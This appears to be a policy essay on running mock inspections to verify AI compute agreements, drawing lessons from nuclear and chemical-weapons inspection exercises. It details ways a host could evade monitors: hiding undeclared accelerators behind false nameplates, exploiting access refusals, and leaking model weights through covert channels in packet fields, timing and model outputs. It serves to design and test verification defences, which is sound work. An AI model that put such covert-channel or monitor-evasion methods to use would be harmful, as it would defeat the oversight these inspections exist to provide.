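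*The United Kingdom-Norway initiative* (2010), the two governments' report on the 2009 visit, records that the inspectors found Torland's cooperation "exemplary." The inspectors were highly confident that the declared objects had gone through the declared process. But the participants also identified several moments when the host might have diverted material or fooled an instrument. For example, the inspectors couldn't seal some shrouded tools because the host needed them during the work, and a shroud could have hidden a shielded container. The participants wondered whether a host would dare to exploit openings that it couldn't have predicted and that were unlikely to recur. A concealment team told to exploit such openings would have helped answer this question.

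In December 2010 the teams swapped roles and moved to a site belonging to Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment. They kept the same treaty documents, and Torland still had to demonstrate compliance. But the planners now described the host as inexperienced with inspections, reactive, and concerned with security above all. According to *The United Kingdom - Norway Initiative*, the planners expected this to cause confrontation and accepted that the inspectors might leave unsatisfied.

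Torland refused to release maps, describe the container's construction, or let inspectors operate any equipment. It admitted four inspectors at a time to the storage building, for no more than 75 minutes. The inspectors thought "facility" meant the room containing the container, while the host meant the whole building, so changing into protective clothing took up much of their visit. They never established whether material could leave by another route. They achieved their overall objectives but had little confidence in the results.

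The comparison is imperfect because the players, the site and the task changed along with the host's manner, and the 2010 visit was only an introduction to the site. But Torland had orders to comply both times, so cheating by the host cannot explain the drop in confidence.

An honest host did even worse in April 2022, when France and Germany ran an exercise called NuDiVe (Nuclear Disarmament Verification) at a research center in Jülich, Germany. Experts from 11 countries took part. The host, a fictional state called Ipindovia, had to dismantle one warhead while inspectors followed its nuclear material from room to room to make sure none disappeared. The inspectors had cameras, seals, radiation detectors and a device that compared an object's radiation with an earlier recording. The organizers supplied detailed procedures for every step.

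In the NuDiVe 2022 exercise, the inspectors were supposed to see an electronic seal put on the container of nuclear material after the notional dismantling, before it left the room. The host team mistakenly believed that the only suitable laptop was in an equipment room, and suggested taking the container there unsealed. An inspector agreed without consulting the team leader. Nobody had checked the equipment room for hidden radioactive material or possible exits, and then a camera failed. Universität Hamburg's *Documentation of the NuDiVe 2022 exercise* describes these incidents as unplanned and mentions no scripted diversion.

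On the recordings, the inspectors saw a member of the host team rummage in a box in the equipment room and later lean over the unsealed container. In their report, which appears in Universität Hamburg's *Supplement to the Documentation of the NuDiVe 2022 exercise*, they concluded that they could not confirm with confidence that the host had kept all the material in place. The host team was confident that no diversion could have occurred and blamed a misunderstanding.

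All three hosts were honest, but the inspectors had high confidence in the friendly one, had low confidence in the secretive one, and failed to verify the one with the broken camera. Because no host cheated, the inspectors' confidence could not be tested against a real case of cheating.

### Drawing lots

The exercise mixes honest rounds with rounds in which the host cheats. Before each round, the control team decides by lot whether there will be a violation and tells only the concealment team. The inspectors know that the host may be cheating, but not how many rounds contain a violation. If they knew that exactly five of ten rounds did, they could approve the remaining rounds without looking once they had found all five.

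A coin toss before each round prevents this kind of counting, but it can produce a lopsided exercise. In ten rounds, there is about a one-in-nine chance that two or fewer, or eight or more, will contain a violation. For a short exercise, it works better to fix the number of rounds with a violation in advance and shuffle the order, as long as the number stays secret.

Honest rounds have to look as busy as cheating ones. If crates arrive at night only in cheating rounds, the inspectors will learn to treat tire marks as a sign of cheating. The concealment team should therefore work just as long before an honest round, moving permitted equipment and hanging genuine nameplates. The honest site should also have some oddities, such as a warm cage that belongs to a real customer, so that the inspectors have a fair chance to make false accusations.

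Keeping a scenario secret from a large team is practical. In 2011, the OPCW, which carries out inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention, sent 25 inspectors to a mock challenge inspection at a chemical plant near Bangkok. OPCW (2011) announced that planners from Thailand, Australia and its own headquarters had written the scenario together, and that the inspectors did not know its details. The planners also did not tell headquarters staff which day the formal request would come, although the timing of the field visit was already known.

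It is unclear whether the Thai host had anything to hide, and no well-documented chemical-weapons or test-ban exercise with scripted concealment has turned up in the public record. The British government told Parliament that its practice challenge inspections instead tested its ability to demonstrate compliance while protecting national security (Hansard 1990). A large test-ban exercise in Jordan in 2014 came a little closer to scripted concealment. In the Arms Control Association's *CTBTO Conducts Major Field Exercise*, the inspected state claims that the seismic and gas readings that prompted the visit were wrong, and negotiates before the inspectors enter the field. A host might dispute evidence this way whether or not it was guilty, so a concealment exercise should allow such disputes in every round.

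### Separating security from concealment

In FT-34, the controllers who escorted the inspectors also coordinated the deceptions. An escort who knows which rack is false may stand too close to it, and inspectors who notice will be detecting the escort's nervousness rather than the violation. An AI exercise can avoid this by not telling the host's security staff what the concealment team has done. The staff protect the same secrets under the same rules in every round, so they use the same tone when refusing to open a customer's cage, whether it contains the customer's servers or 512 undeclared chips.

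The table shows one way to divide the work and the knowledge.

| Team | Knows whether the round is honest | Job |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors | No | Examine the site and give a verdict |
| Security staff and escorts | No | Apply the access rules and protect real secrets |
| Concealment team | Yes | Hide the violation, or do harmless work that looks similar |
| Disclosure specialists | No | Note every protected detail that comes into view |
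| Control team | Yes | Draw the lot, enforce the rules and keep the record |

The security staff should list their restrictions before the control team draws the lot, including the minimum they will show of each sensitive area and what they will offer in place of full access. Otherwise a concealment team could ask for a convenient new restriction after choosing its hiding place. The concealment team may exploit any restriction on the list, such as the ban on entering cages, but may not add to the list or give orders to the escorts.

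A cheating host can use ordinary restrictions to hinder inspectors. When Torland limited visits to 75 minutes in 2010, it cited rules on explosives and radiation. According to the UK-Norway planners, it also wanted short visits by small groups because they were easier to manage. The inspectors had no way to tell the two motives apart.

A host's helpful behavior can also mislead inspectors. *The Conduct of Challenge Inspections Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Tucker, 2002) includes a British official's lessons from trial inspections at government sites. When a host seemed too helpful, the inspectors became suspicious and felt they were being led. The official advised hosts to be forthcoming, but not overly so.

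Britain and the United States saw a similar effect in their own series of exercises. The National Nuclear Security Administration, the American agency responsible for nuclear weapons, compared two of the visits. At Britain's Burghfield plant in 2002, selected staff answered questions in their own words, which worked well and revealed nothing sensitive. At Pantex in 2006, staff read out prepared answers, and the visitors at first wondered whether they were real employees. If staff use scripted answers only in rounds where the host is cheating, the scripts will reveal the cheating. The security staff should therefore choose one style and use it in every round.

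The largest exercise in the series, the Warhead Monitored Dismantlement exercise of 2010 and 2011, showed that the host's confidence can suffer too. *Review of the U.S.-U.K. Warhead Monitored Dismantlement Exercise* (Hauck and Russell, 2016) explained that Americans played the state of Tachonia and Britons played Avalonia. The two sides negotiated over equipment and procedures for about 18 months. American monitors then visited Burghfield in November 2011 to verify the dismantling of a realistic mock warhead that contained real nuclear material. The stated aims were to negotiate procedures, test equipment and follow the material through the plant, and did not include catching a cheat.

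The friction came from authentication, the checks inspectors use to confirm that nobody has tampered with an instrument. The monitors didn't expect to explain these checks. The host thought it should have an equal say, because a mistake could lead the monitors to withhold verification unfairly. *Human Factors in Verifying Warhead Dismantlement*, a summary by the Federation of American Scientists, quotes the two researchers as saying that the monitors found the host's questions "intrusive and controlling." When the monitors rebuffed the host, it began to doubt that they sincerely wanted to cooperate. Organizers should therefore decide before the exercise who may examine which instrument and who must explain their actions to whom. Otherwise, they may mistake a dispute over procedure for evidence of cheating.

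Keeping the escorts ignorant makes the exercise less realistic. A real violator would probably brief its chief escort, who could then steer the inspectors away or arrange a well-timed fire alarm. Ignorant staff can also expose the concealment by accident, as a technician did in 1967 by mentioning the altered instrument. An organizer with enough rounds could tell the chief escort the truth in some of them and analyze those separately. The rounds with ignorant escorts should come first, because they show how much the host can conceal using the access rules alone.

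The exercise needs enough people to fill all these roles. In 2009, the inspectors sometimes outnumbered Torland's staff, and some could have taken measurements unsupervised. Arms Control Association's *Did Maridia Conduct a Nuclear Test Explosion?* notes that the inspected state's team in Jordan had only about 25 members, fewer than it would have had in reality. At Jülich, technicians brought in to run the instruments also watched the inspectors, and the organizers sometimes did the host's work. At one point, an inspector faced six people he took for hosts; the technicians wore the same red shirts as the host team. Different shirts would have helped, but people with two jobs would still have confused the record of who did what.

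### Preparation, budget and inside knowledge

A concealment team with one afternoon and few materials will make the inspectors look more effective than they would be against a real host, which could prepare for months. The organizer can't reproduce that, but can set the preparation time in advance and report it with the results. Running the exercise with two or three different preparation times, such as two days and six weeks, would show whether detection falls quickly as the host gets more time.

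The budget should cover staff hours and purchases, and the control team should record how much of each the concealment team uses. If a false nameplate and twenty hours of work defeat an inspection, the access rules have a serious weakness. The same rules may be adequate against most hosts if defeating the inspection requires rebuilding a cooling system, because that much construction is expensive and leaves traces.

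It is harder to decide how much to limit what the concealment team knows. A real host would have negotiated the inspection procedures and would probably have seen the instruments, as Avalonia had after its 18 months of talks. The participants at Jülich received the manuals and procedures a few weeks before the exercise. The concealment team should therefore know the treaty, the access rules and how the instruments work. It should not know which servers the inspectors will choose at random, or what they say to each other in their own office.

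Choosing equipment at random is less useful if the host can swap the chosen items afterwards. In 2010, Torland supplied the seals for the container, and the inspectors picked two sets at random. They took one set away to test and put the other in a clear bag so that it would stay in view until it was used on the container. The selection worked, but both sides lost sight of the seals at times before the host's staff applied them. Torland had no orders to swap them. A concealment team should be free to use such an opportunity even if it hadn't planned to, since real hosts can improvise.

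The inspectors also need preparation, or the results will reflect their inexperience. Before NuDiVe 2022, the pandemic prevented the teams from meeting in person. In a survey, four of the six inspectors reported little or no verification experience or technical understanding, and two of the four hosts who responded called themselves novices. The organizers had assumed everyone would study the procedures alone. A day of practice with an honest host, outside the scored rounds, would expose the worst misunderstandings.

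### Forbidden acts and stopping rules

A data center in use has real customers and real secrets, so some tricks must be off limits. The concealment team should not tamper with fire protection or emergency power, open customers' data, or put false information into records that the site needs after the exercise. It should not threaten inspectors or break into their personal devices. Every prohibition makes the host weaker than a determined state would be, so the organizers should publish the list of prohibitions with the results.

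The control team can simulate some forbidden acts on paper. The NuDiVe inspectors would not rely entirely on the two colleagues who had watched the container while the camera was down, because the host might have distracted, coerced or bribed them. To explore this without a real bribe, the control team can hand an inspector a card saying that she has accepted one, and see whether her colleagues' routines catch the resulting false report. Exercise staff call such an intervention an inject.

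Inspectors need limits as well. At Jülich, inspectors asked the host to copy files onto a storage device they had brought, and the host plugged it into a secure terminal, which the organizers called a serious breach. At an AI company, doing the same could expose model weights to whatever was on the device.

How strictly the control team should enforce the agreed procedures is debatable. After the 2019 NuDiVe exercise, the evaluators recommended more flexibility. After the 2022 exercise, a new evaluation team recommended allowing departures from procedure only in response to unexpected problems, and only as injects from a controller. That rule would probably have prevented the trip to the equipment room. But a clever host in a concealment exercise would propose that kind of trip, because it had a plausible technical excuse and required persuading only one tired inspector. If only controllers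 can change the plan, the exercise can't test whether inspectors would refuse such a proposal.

A better rule for a concealment exercise allows either side to propose a change and the other to refuse it, with a controller recording both the proposal and the answer. The control team intervenes only when a change would endanger somebody or make the round impossible to judge. Written procedures are still necessary, because inspectors can't recognize a departure from a routine that nobody has defined. In a 2008 rehearsal at Burghfield, players repeatedly had to step out of their roles to agree on assumptions, and the National Nuclear Security Administration concluded that organizers should document procedures beforehand.

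The control team should also decide in advance when to stop a round. Danger to people or equipment ends it immediately. This includes ordinary hazards such as heat. The inspectors at Jülich overheated in their protective suits and reported dehydration and dizziness, and hot aisles in a data center are uncomfortable too. A leak of real weights or customer data should also end the round, since the host's security staff then have a real incident to handle.

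The round should continue to its planned finish even if the inspectors find the hidden chips on the first morning. The controllers can note the time of discovery. If discovery ended the round, successful rounds would be shorter and would expose fewer secrets for that reason alone, which would distort any comparison of detection and disclosure. If equipment fails, the controllers can repair it and continue, repeat the affected step, or void the round, but they should decide by written criteria, regardless of which side benefits.

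### Recording the truth before play

Before the inspectors arrive, the control team records what the concealment team has hidden, with serial numbers, locations, photographs and times. It seals the record and gives a copy to someone outside the exercise. It also states which access level should reveal the violation, as the organizers of FT-34 did for their fakes. If the concealment team later moves something, a controller adds the change and the time to the record.

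Honest rounds need the same care. The control team has to do its own count of the hall, with full access, before certifying that the site matches its declaration. Otherwise, a forgotten pallet of old accelerators in a storeroom would make the declaration false without anyone knowing, and an inspector who correctly reported it would be marked down for a false alarm.

Controllers with clocks should then follow the play, because the players will remember it differently. After the NuDiVe exercise, the host team reported that an inspector had kept the container in sight throughout the move. The inspectors, working from the camera footage, reported that their colleague had left it alone in the equipment room while he talked in the corridor. The camera failure lasted a few minutes according to the organizers and more than 20 according to the inspectors. Four evaluators observed the exercise, but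 their job was to record behavior and opinions, and the players still disagreed about where the container had been and who could see it.

The note has to stay sealed until the inspectors have put their conclusions in writing. British and American scientists followed this order in June 2005 at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, in a measurement campaign called Rocky Ridge. They measured a series of objects and discussed what each one was. They then received a mock treaty declaration for each object and decided whether their measurements were consistent with it, inconsistent with it, or insufficient to tell. They learned what the objects were only after that. The order matters just as much in a data center, because an inspector who has just heard about the false nameplate will easily come to believe they had suspected that cage all along.

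## Deciding what the inspectors may see

A rule that inspectors "may view the hall under escort" could allow a glance through a gap or an hour with the server doors open. Unless the organizers specify which, two rounds under the same rule may test different inspections. FT-34 avoided this with four written levels of access to weapons, and an AI site needs its own levels.

### Five levels for a data center

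The scale below is an illustration for the imagined hall with 4,096 accelerators. No treaty or published proposal uses it. Each level includes all the access inspectors had at the lower ones.

| Level | Secrets it still protects | Secrets it exposes | Violations it leaves possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Declaration and exterior | Everything indoors | Rough size of the site, from its power supply and cooling | Almost anything inside the building |
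| 2. Escorted walk, equipment covered | Chip models, cabling, customers' cages, all software | Floor plan, number of racks, security routines | Undeclared chips under a cover or behind a false nameplate |
| 3. Counting and identity checks on sampled machines | Cabling, how busy the chips are, what they compute | Exact equipment, its age and where the host bought it | Extra cables, a forbidden run on declared chips, machines missing from the list that inspectors sample |
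| 4. Power or network measurement | Model weights, code, customers' data | When large jobs start and stop, how often equipment fails, how much capacity is spare | A run disguised as permitted work, chips that the meters don't cover |
| 5. Rerunning sampled work in a jointly trusted facility | All work outside the sample, and the sample too if the facility is secure | Verdicts on the sample, or its weights, code and data if the facility leaks | Work that leaves no record, chips that the records don't cover |

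Level 1 gives inspectors little more than a passerby can see. Axios' *What it's like inside the data centers powering the AI boom* (2026) describes data centers as huge windowless warehouses with substations and cooling equipment in plain view, and its reporter counted almost 40 diesel generators at one site. This equipment suggests how much electricity a site can use, but doesn't show which chips use it or for what.

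At level 3, the host may offer a live video tour instead of a visit. IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* rates such tours as cheaper than on-site inspections but easier to stage, for example with synthetic video. A chip can also already prove electronically to an outsider that it is a genuine Nvidia product with current security updates, according to *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property*, a talk published by FAR.AI. But inspectors receive this proof only from chips that the host connects for the purpose, so this check would miss the 512 accelerators behind the false nameplate.

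Hosts will disagree about which level would harm them most. An AI company may fear level 5, because it could lose the model in a leak. A defense ministry may object to level 3, because knowing the exact equipment in the hall would help a rival estimate how much computing the state could mobilize. The organizers should therefore ask the host's security staff to rank the exposures before the exercise, rather than assume that higher levels are always worse.

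Levels 4 and 5 could even swap order. A month of raw power readings reveals the timing of a company's research, while a closed facility that released only verdicts would reveal almost nothing. Whether such a facility is possible depends on instruments that mostly exist only as designs.

### A green light or a red one

The information barrier that British and Norwegian researchers worked on for warhead inspections is a layer of electronics or software between the detector and the inspector (*Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence*, 2017). The two sides first agree on a question, such as whether an object contains more than a certain mass of plutonium. The detector measures the object, a processor compares the reading with the agreed limit, and a green or red light shows the result. In a data center, the detector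 could be a power meter, and the question could be whether the hall's power consumption last month looked like training.

*Nuclear Disarmament Verification via Resonant Phenomena* (2017) explains that the properties a barrier tests for must be quite broad, since a precise one would reveal the warhead's design. Broad properties are easier to fake, however. An alternative is to compare each object with a template, a warhead that everyone accepts as real. A state that relies on its missiles for deterrence is unlikely to arm them with fakes, so inspectors could get a template by picking a warhead at random from a deployed missile during a surprise visit.

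An AI operator has no obvious equivalent of the deployed missile. If the operator supplies the sample power reading used as the template for "normal inference," it can mix some training into the sample, and later training will match the template. A good task for the concealment team is therefore to find a forbidden activity that turns the light green without anyone touching the device.

Inspectors fear that the host has rigged the device to show a passing result, and the host fears that the device stores or transmits what it measures. Cankaya points to two American systems, CIVET and TRIS, as precedents for releasing only a harmless conclusion. But he also says that three decades of work failed to produce electronics that both sides could trust, except for extremely simple chips. Researchers have shown that a manufacturer can sabotage a chip by changing only the distribution of impurities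 in the silicon, a change that would probably be invisible even under an electron microscope.

Some researchers have therefore removed the digital electronics. *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (2016) demonstrated a non-electronic neutron technique that can confirm two objects are identical without revealing their shape or composition. A host that submits a fake risks leaking information through the mismatch, which discourages cheating. *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and Electric Cryptography* (2026) reports a fully analog barrier that rejected a fake made of depleted uranium and passed honest objects made of highly enriched uranium. These are laboratory results. According to *Quantifying Privacy in Nuclear Warhead Authentication Protocols* (2018), fear of leaks had kept warhead authentication out of practical use for more than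 fifty years.

The nearest AI counterpart in Cankaya's survey is Agentic Witnessing, in which a language model reads private files and may answer only "true", "false", "unsure" or "error". It relies on protected areas inside commercial chips, and Cankaya doubts that rival states would trust them.

Even a perfect barrier can reveal the hall's electricity consumption if inspectors may ask unlimited questions. If they can choose a new limit each time and ask whether consumption exceeded it, each answer can halve the range of possible values, so ten answers can narrow it to 1/1,024 of its original width. The two sides should therefore fix the questions and their number in advance. Someone also has to check that the meter is on the cable that feeds the hall, that no other cable feeds it, and that the device on the wall is the one both sides tested.

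### Fingerprints of all the traffic

Network traffic reveals more than power use does, but no operator will let a rival read it. Inspectors can instead hold a hash of the traffic, which is a short string that a computer calculates from the data. Nobody can recover the data from the hash, and changing a single letter of the data produces a completely different hash. Handing over a hash is what cryptographers call a commitment, because the host can't alter the data later without the inspectors noticing.

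Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, designed a gateway that would commit a host to everything entering and leaving its data center. It would work as follows:

1. Every wire between the cluster and the outside world passes through the gateway.
2. A component called an active warden overwrites the parts of each packet where the host could hide a message, using random numbers that neither side controls. It also releases packets on a fixed schedule, because the gaps between them could carry a message too.
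3. A processor that the inspectors rely on hashes the contents in groups of packets.
4. The hashes go to the inspectors over an optical fiber. A glass splitter gives the host an identical copy, so it can recompute every hash and confirm that nothing else is leaving.
5. The host keeps the traffic itself. Months later, the inspectors can pick any hash and require the host to submit the matching data to a closed facility.

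The warden matters because a client can leak a lot of data through many small choices. A client that can choose between two port numbers can hide one bit in each request, which comes to about 10 megabytes a day at 1,000 requests a second.

In this design, each side trusts its own processors, and both trust the glass splitter. Cankaya argues that this is reasonable because a splitter is just fused fibers, which either side can examine under a microscope. The host also has to trust that the hashes hide its data. They wouldn't if each hash covered only one token (the word or word fragment that a language model produces at each step), because the inspectors could hash all 200,000 or so possible tokens in advance and use the list to read the host's output. Cankaya and colleagues suggest putting at least ten tokens in each message, or hashing larger groups of packets.

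For inspectors, the biggest remaining gap is the output of the AI model itself. Reruns of a model can differ slightly because of rounding, so inspectors have to tolerate small deviations, and a host can hide data in them. The design paper puts this at about 0.1 bits per token. A cluster of 200,000 chips, each producing 2,000 tokens a second, could then leak

0.1 × 2,000 × 200,000 = 4 × 10⁷ bits per second,

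enough to send out a one-terabyte model in about 2.3 days. This is a worst case, with every chip fully busy and the host in control of every output. Faked breakdowns, by comparison, would carry only about 1,000 bits a day. Closing the larger gap requires computations that inspectors can repeat exactly.

The gateway also can't stop a forbidden run, though it makes the result harder to get out. A host could train a forbidden model, use it inside the building, and send out only its conclusions. A thousand bits a day is too little to move a model, but it is enough to send a sentence. Taps closer to the chips would capture more, but Baker and colleagues expect them to be very difficult to install.

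Nobody had built the gateway when the design appeared in April 2026. The team's software simulation processed about 39 megabits a second, but it estimated roughly 320 gigabits a second for a cluster of 100,000 chips. The team argued that this gap was manageable because others had already built the separate parts, including wardens that handle 100 gigabits a second, and that a small team could make a demonstration device in a few months. Storage looks affordable, since a year of traffic from such a cluster would fill about €22.5 million worth of hard drives, less than 1% of what the data center costs.

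MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026) notes that taps work only if they intercept all or almost all communication, and the host can also signal by radio or over power lines. The concealment team should look for the easiest route that avoids the gateway. An exercise can test one such route without any gateway. The control team gives the concealment team a small storage drive labeled "model weights" and sees whether a technician can carry it out past the guards.

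### Doing the work again

The hashes are useful only if somebody checks a few of them. Anyone with the same inputs and settings can repeat a computation and compare the results, so inspectors don't have to find a separate trustworthy template, as warhead inspectors do.

In Cankaya's system overview, the inspectors pick hashes at random and send their request over a one-way data link into a sealed room in the host's building. The host supplies the matching traffic, a statement of what work produced it, and the information needed to repeat that work, such as the model weights, the software versions and the number of requests the chips processed together. Three small computer clusters, one trusted by the host, one by the inspectors and one by a third party, receive identical copies.

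Each cluster checks the data against the hashes, repeats the computation, and tests whether the work was allowed. The fast chips that repeat the computation receive only the inputs, so a rigged chip can't pass by copying the expected answer. The three clusters release a minimal result if they agree and nothing if they disagree. Both sides see exactly what leaves the room.

Scher and Thiergart call mutually trusted computing infrastructure "a tall order." Cankaya answers that no digital part needs both sides' trust if each side can check the others' output. This works only if the three clusters don't share a weakness, so they need different suppliers and software. The room also needs much stricter guarding than the rest of the data center, because devices the inspectors control would handle the host's weights and customer data there. Cankaya warns that a leak of even a few bits could matter.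 He thinks the room could be as small as three server racks, which would at least make it practical to guard.

Sampling keeps the work manageable. If a share *p* of the host's records is false and inspectors check *n* of them at random, the chance of hitting at least one false record is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

With 300 checks, inspectors have a 95% chance of catching a host that falsifies 1% of its records, and with 3,000 checks they have the same chance of catching one that falsifies 0.1%. The number of checks needed doesn't depend on the size of the site. At a site with 100,000 H100s, a host could complete the year-long hidden run by diverting 8% of its computing time. If it covered that time with an equal share of false records, inspectors would have a 95% chance of catching it after 36 checks.

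A sensible host would report the time spent on hidden work as maintenance or idle capacity, and its records of the remaining work would all be true. Rerunning that work can't expose the concealment, so inspectors also have to account for the hours when the chips were reportedly unused. One possibility is to fill a server's memory with random data and ask for pieces of it at unpredictable moments. A server can read its own memory in 70 to 200 nanoseconds but needs one or two microseconds to fetch data from another server, so a slow answer suggests that its memory holds something else. According to Cankaya, nobody has yet shown that a probe on the network can detect this difference.

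Exact repetition is more developed. Cankaya has reproduced the computations of Qwen3 4B, a model with four billion parameters, in software that imitates the original chips' rounding. He has not built the sealed room, and he leaves open how to install its equipment and supply it with power securely.

He also leaves open what happens after a mismatch, which could mean a false record, a software bug or a cosmic ray. A concealment team could do the most good here, by trying to find out how many mismatches a host can blame on faulty hardware before the inspectors act. The two sides also need an agreed procedure for investigating mismatches, which the same exercise would test.

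Cankaya's backup plan replaces the sealed room with zero-knowledge proofs, which let a host prove that it did a computation correctly without revealing the private data involved. Producing these proofs is slow. A method called zkLLM needed 803 seconds on one graphics chip to prove one pass of a 13-billion-parameter model over 2,048 tokens. But inspectors need to check only a small sample of the host's inference. Cankaya calculates that 100 chips in a fleet of 200,000 could produce about 11,000 proofs a day. If all were valid, inspectors could be 95% confident that less than 0.028% of the inference broke the rules. He estimates that a model a hundred times larger would need ten times as many chips for the same assurance.

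Such proofs suit questions with exact answers, such as whether the host used an approved model. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) looks at harder cases, in which a check depends on an outside judgment or measurement, such as a physician's opinion or a laboratory test. It cites earlier work showing limits on efficient verification in these cases, even when nothing has to be kept private. Checking compliance with a rule against using AI for covert influence campaigns would probably require an outside judgment.

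### What people still have to look at

With the instruments, inspectors would need to know less about the host's computations, but somebody would have to check more things physically. Cankaya wants continuous monitoring of everyone who enters the data center, the devices they handle, the tap cables, any suspicious radio or sound signals, and the outside perimeter. People would also examine random samples of the splitters, sensors and seals, and take some parts to a laboratory.

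Inspectors may need to see some things the host wants to keep secret. To confirm that no wire bypasses the gateway, an inspector has to follow the cabling, which the imagined host won't let anyone photograph. In that scenario, a sketch of the cable trays counted as a disclosure, but under a tapping agreement, studying the trays might be the inspector's job. The host could reduce the conflict by putting the boundary around a whole building, so that inspectors need to see only where cables cross the outer wall. But inspectors would then know less about what happens inside, and the host could more easily hide a computation whose results never leave the building.

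Cankaya and colleagues also exclude undeclared chips from the scope of their design, so even a site with a perfect gateway and sealed room would still need someone to open the customer's cage to check for them.

The organizers should therefore not treat level 5 as a substitute for level 2 or 3. They can test the combination cheaply by simulating the instruments. A controller gives the inspectors the result a working gateway would produce, and the concealment team tries to exploit the walls, doors and people around the gateway. This would show whether the inspectors could still catch the host if the gateway worked, but not whether it does work.

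### Whether better checks lead to new demands

In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026), a professor at Canada's Western University, doubts that better instruments will settle what inspectors may see. He imagines an agreement between the United States and China to declare every training run above a certain size. Access that reassures one side, he argues, also exposes the other side's secrets, so the inspected state restricts it. The restrictions leave doubt about compliance, which domestic opponents of the agreement use to demand a higher standard of proof. Meeting that standard requires more access, which makes the inspected state more worried about spying, and the cycle repeats.

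Better analysis can speed this up. A series of harmless summaries may reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, especially if a rival combines them with satellite images, job advertisements and power data. The host also has to consider what a rival might use future AI systems to extract from stored data. Daley concludes that a stronger monitor can make agreement harder to reach.

His historical example is the nuclear test ban. In early 1963, the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. Both numbers were political judgments about how much doubt a government could accept, not findings from seismology. The treaty signed that year left out underground tests, which were the kind that needed intrusive inspection. Opponents of a complete ban could also point to a real technique for muffling an explosion in a large underground cavity. The technique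 depended on uncertain assumptions about geology and construction, but opponents could treat any remaining possibility of cheating as a reason to reject the whole treaty.

If a concealment team hides 512 chips behind a nameplate, a treaty's opponents will use the result to argue that AI agreements are unverifiable, whatever the team's budget or the size of the violation. As a remedy, Daley proposes agreeing on the threat in advance, disclosing who paid for the tests, having others repeat them, and publishing the uncertainty along with the conclusions while protecting sensitive methods.

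He also wants cooperative monitoring to have "filterability", meaning that the answer about compliance can be separated from everything else and the host can check what the monitor collected, kept and passed on. Designers of privacy-preserving checks can reply that they are building this. In Cankaya's system, confidential data never leaves the host's site, even in encrypted form, and the host sees a copy of everything that goes out. A rival that stored the output for decades would have only hashes and verdicts. The designers can also reply that inspectors with new demands could run new software on old records without installing new hardware or entering another room. *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property* proposes extending existing chip checks to a whole data center, with tamper-evident cameras that outsiders could access.

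This answers Daley's worry about raw data better than his worry about politics. A system that can answer new questions about old records may also encourage governments to ask them, and each answer reveals something. Cankaya accepts that deliberate faults could leak information one bit at a time and that the sides would need to limit them. Daley grants that a zero-knowledge protocol can bound what it reveals under stated assumptions. He denies that it can determine how much remaining risk a government should accept, and the designers don't claim that it can. He regards filterability against a hostile state as unproven, which is fair while the gateway and the sealed room exist only as designs. But his own circle is also unproven, since he supports it with history and reasoning rather than measurements of how either side's demands change.

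A mock inspection could test parts of both positions. To test filterability, the organizers would give the disclosure specialists everything the instruments released, along with public satellite images and job advertisements, and ask them to reconstruct the host's schedule and capacity. The host's staff would grade the answers. To test the circle, the organizers would ask officials from both sides to write down what detection rate they would accept and what access they would grant, once before the first round and again after seeing the results. If officials got the detection rate they had said they would accept and then asked for a higher one, that would be some evidence for Daley's position, although officials in an exercise have no legislature to persuade.

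## Hiding chips and cluster capacity

In one round, the host gives the inspectors a false inventory. The inspectors have level 3 access, so they may open and identify machines of their choice. Suppose the host declares 1,000 racks with 32 H100s each, and the concealment team must hide another 1,600 H100s, enough to fill 50 racks. A forbidden run lasting a year would need 8,000 chips, so the round tests whether the host can hide a fifth of that number.

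To falsify the inventory, the concealment team can put the 50 racks in a space that the declaration omits or describes as something else, such as a storeroom. It can also put the extra chips among declared ones, so that 50 of the 1,000 racks hold 64 accelerators instead of 32. Or it can report the correct number of chips but understate what they can do, either by declaring fast chips as slower ones or by not declaring the links that join small permitted groups into a large cluster.

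Scher and Thiergart expect that a host could hide AI chips among other computers so easily that inspectors could not rely on searches to find them. From a distance, an accelerator looks much like any other computer. Inspectors therefore need checks that narrow down where extra chips could be.

### Opening 45 racks out of 1,000

The inspectors don't have time to open every rack, so they choose some at random. If the list has *N* racks, *M* of them misdeclared, and the inspectors open *n*, the chance that they open at least one misdeclared rack is

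1 − C(*N* − *M*, *n*) / C(*N*, *n*),

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things out of *a*. The fraction is the share of all possible samples that miss every misdeclared rack. With 50 misdeclared racks out of 1,000 and a sample of 45, the chance is 1 − C(950, 45) / C(1000, 45), or 91%.

A small site needs slightly fewer checks but a much larger share of its racks. In a borrowed hall with 100 racks, five of them misdeclared, inspectors need to open 37 for the same 91% chance of detection. An organizer with a small hall could instead simulate the random draw with 1,000 numbered cards, and use the real racks to test whether inspectors recognize a misdeclared rack when they open it. The formula assumes they always do. If they recognize only half of the misdeclared racks they open, the 91% falls to 68%.

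The choice of what to sample also matters. Scher and Thiergart propose that inspectors check for a random sample of the chips they expect to find. This can reveal that a host has moved declared chips elsewhere, but not that it has extra chips, because those aren't on the list. To find extra chips, inspectors have to pick racks on the floor, count everything inside, and trace it back to the list. Even opening all 1,000 racks on the floor would not reveal racks in an undeclared room.

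Serial numbers are a weak way to match chips to the list, because a host can copy them. Scher and Thiergart propose giving each chip an identity that is harder to fake, such as a secret key stored inside it or a measurement of tiny physical differences between chips. They estimate that this would take one to three years. Many AI chips can already do some version of this, but it is unclear whether these versions would withstand a determined state.

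### Refusals and exclusions

Now suppose that the host may refuse to open any three of the selected racks, without offering another check. The sample of 45 contains 2.25 misdeclared racks on average, and the host uses its refusals on those. The inspectors succeed only if the sample contains at least four, which happens 18% of the time. In general, if the host has *r* refusals, the chance of detection is

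1 − Σ C(*M*, *k*) × C(*N* − *M*, *n* − *k*) / C(*N*, *n*), summed over *k* from 0 to *r*.

The table shows how detection changes with the rule. All rows assume that inspectors recognize a misdeclared rack when they open it.

| Rule for the 45 selected racks | Chance of detection |
|---|---|
| No refusals | 91% |
| One refusal, chosen by a host who knows which racks are false | 67% |
| Two such refusals | 39% |
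| Three such refusals | 18% |
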